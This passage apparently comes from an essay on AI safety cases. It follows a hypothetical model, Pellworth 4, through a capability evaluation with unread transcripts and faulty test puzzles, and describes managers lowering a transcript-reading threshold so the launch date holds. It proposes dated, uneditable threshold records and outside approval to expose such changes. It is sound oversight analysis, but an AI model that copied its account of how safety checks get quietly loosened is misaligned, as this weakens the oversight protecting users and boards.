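| Confidence in the top claim | None, because the claim is unsupported | 95% |
| Transcripts | 1,500 of 1,800 read | "Independent reviewers examined the transcripts" |
| Faulty puzzles | 30 found, reruns incomplete | Counted as failures by the model |
| Person who can refuse | An acting head, untested | Not mentioned |
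| Open doubts | Four, unless Pellworth has repaired some | None |

The faulty puzzles could change the conclusion. The model solved 72 puzzles and needed 90 to match an apprentice. If it can solve 18 of the 30 faulty puzzles once they are fixed, it reaches the apprentice's score, and the argument for releasing it fails. By week 8 the readers have found the problem, but the safety case still lists the score as 72.

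The unread transcripts matter less, but a serious finding that appears in only one transcript has a one-in-six chance of being among the 300 nobody read.

The chief executive knows what happened, having split the team and approved the new date. But the departure came up in a meeting about staff and the launch date in a meeting about competitors, and nothing in the safety case connected either decision to the test results. Although nobody has lied to the board, members who read only the case wouldn't learn of either event.

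A clearer presentation could make this worse. Barrett and colleagues recommend giving executives diagrams of confidence rather than text, and describe software that colors each part of an argument by its level of confidence. In the first run, this would help by making the four failed claims stand out. In the second, the software could not color claims that were missing from the argument, so the executives would see a diagram with no warnings.

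Pellworth 4 may well be harmless in both runs. Stating the premises gives the company a reason to finish the tests before its customers discover any harm, although it doesn't make the model safer.

### When management changes the threshold

In a variant of the first run, Pellworth repairs the authority and escalation claims properly but wants to keep the early date. On the Monday of week 6, management lowers the required reading time from an average of ten minutes per transcript to eight, saying that readers have become more efficient.

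The change is larger than it looks because the readers have already spent ten minutes on each of the first 600 transcripts. They can bring the overall average down to eight by spending seven minutes on each of the other 1,200. That takes 140 hours, or 14 working days for two readers, so they finish on the Thursday of week 8, one day before the decision. The staffing claim now counts as true. Hurried readers are also likely to report fewer faulty puzzles, which leaves fewer to rerun, so the testing-time claim may appear to hold as well.

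The safety case's final version shows only that readers spent at least eight minutes per transcript, as required. To expose the change, Pellworth needs a dated record of every threshold, kept where managers can't edit it:

| Entry | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Week 1 | Threshold set at ten minutes, because 50 careful trial readings took that long on average |
| Week 5, Friday | Two readers leave. The staffing claim lapses |
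| Week 6, Monday | Launch moves forward ten working days |
| Week 6, Monday | Threshold lowered to eight minutes. Proposed by the head of product, with no new trial readings |

The record of defeaters that Bloomfield and Rushby recommend would also show that someone closed the defeater about readers' other duties by changing the threshold, while the two readers were still working on a product. The reading log would confirm this, because the time per transcript would drop on the day the threshold changed, whereas readers gaining experience would probably have sped up gradually. Under the rule, any loosening makes a claim lapse until someone outside the team approves the change, so that person would see all of this before the launch.

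Management could have kept the ten-minute threshold and openly accepted the 300 unread transcripts as a remaining doubt. But small doubts can add up. In an example from Bloomfield and Rushby's 2025 report, ten unresolved warnings from a program that checks software might be acceptable, but 100 might not. Pellworth would have found it hard to defend 300 unread transcripts by that standard, but the board could at least have seen what it was accepting.

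It's also possible that seven minutes is enough, and the planted errors can help settle this. If readers found 16 of 20 at the old pace and 15 of 20 at the new one, management has some support for the change, although a moderate decline could go undetected in a sample that small. If they found only 6 of 20 at the new pace, the auditor should restore the old threshold and have someone reread the transcripts from week 6 onward.
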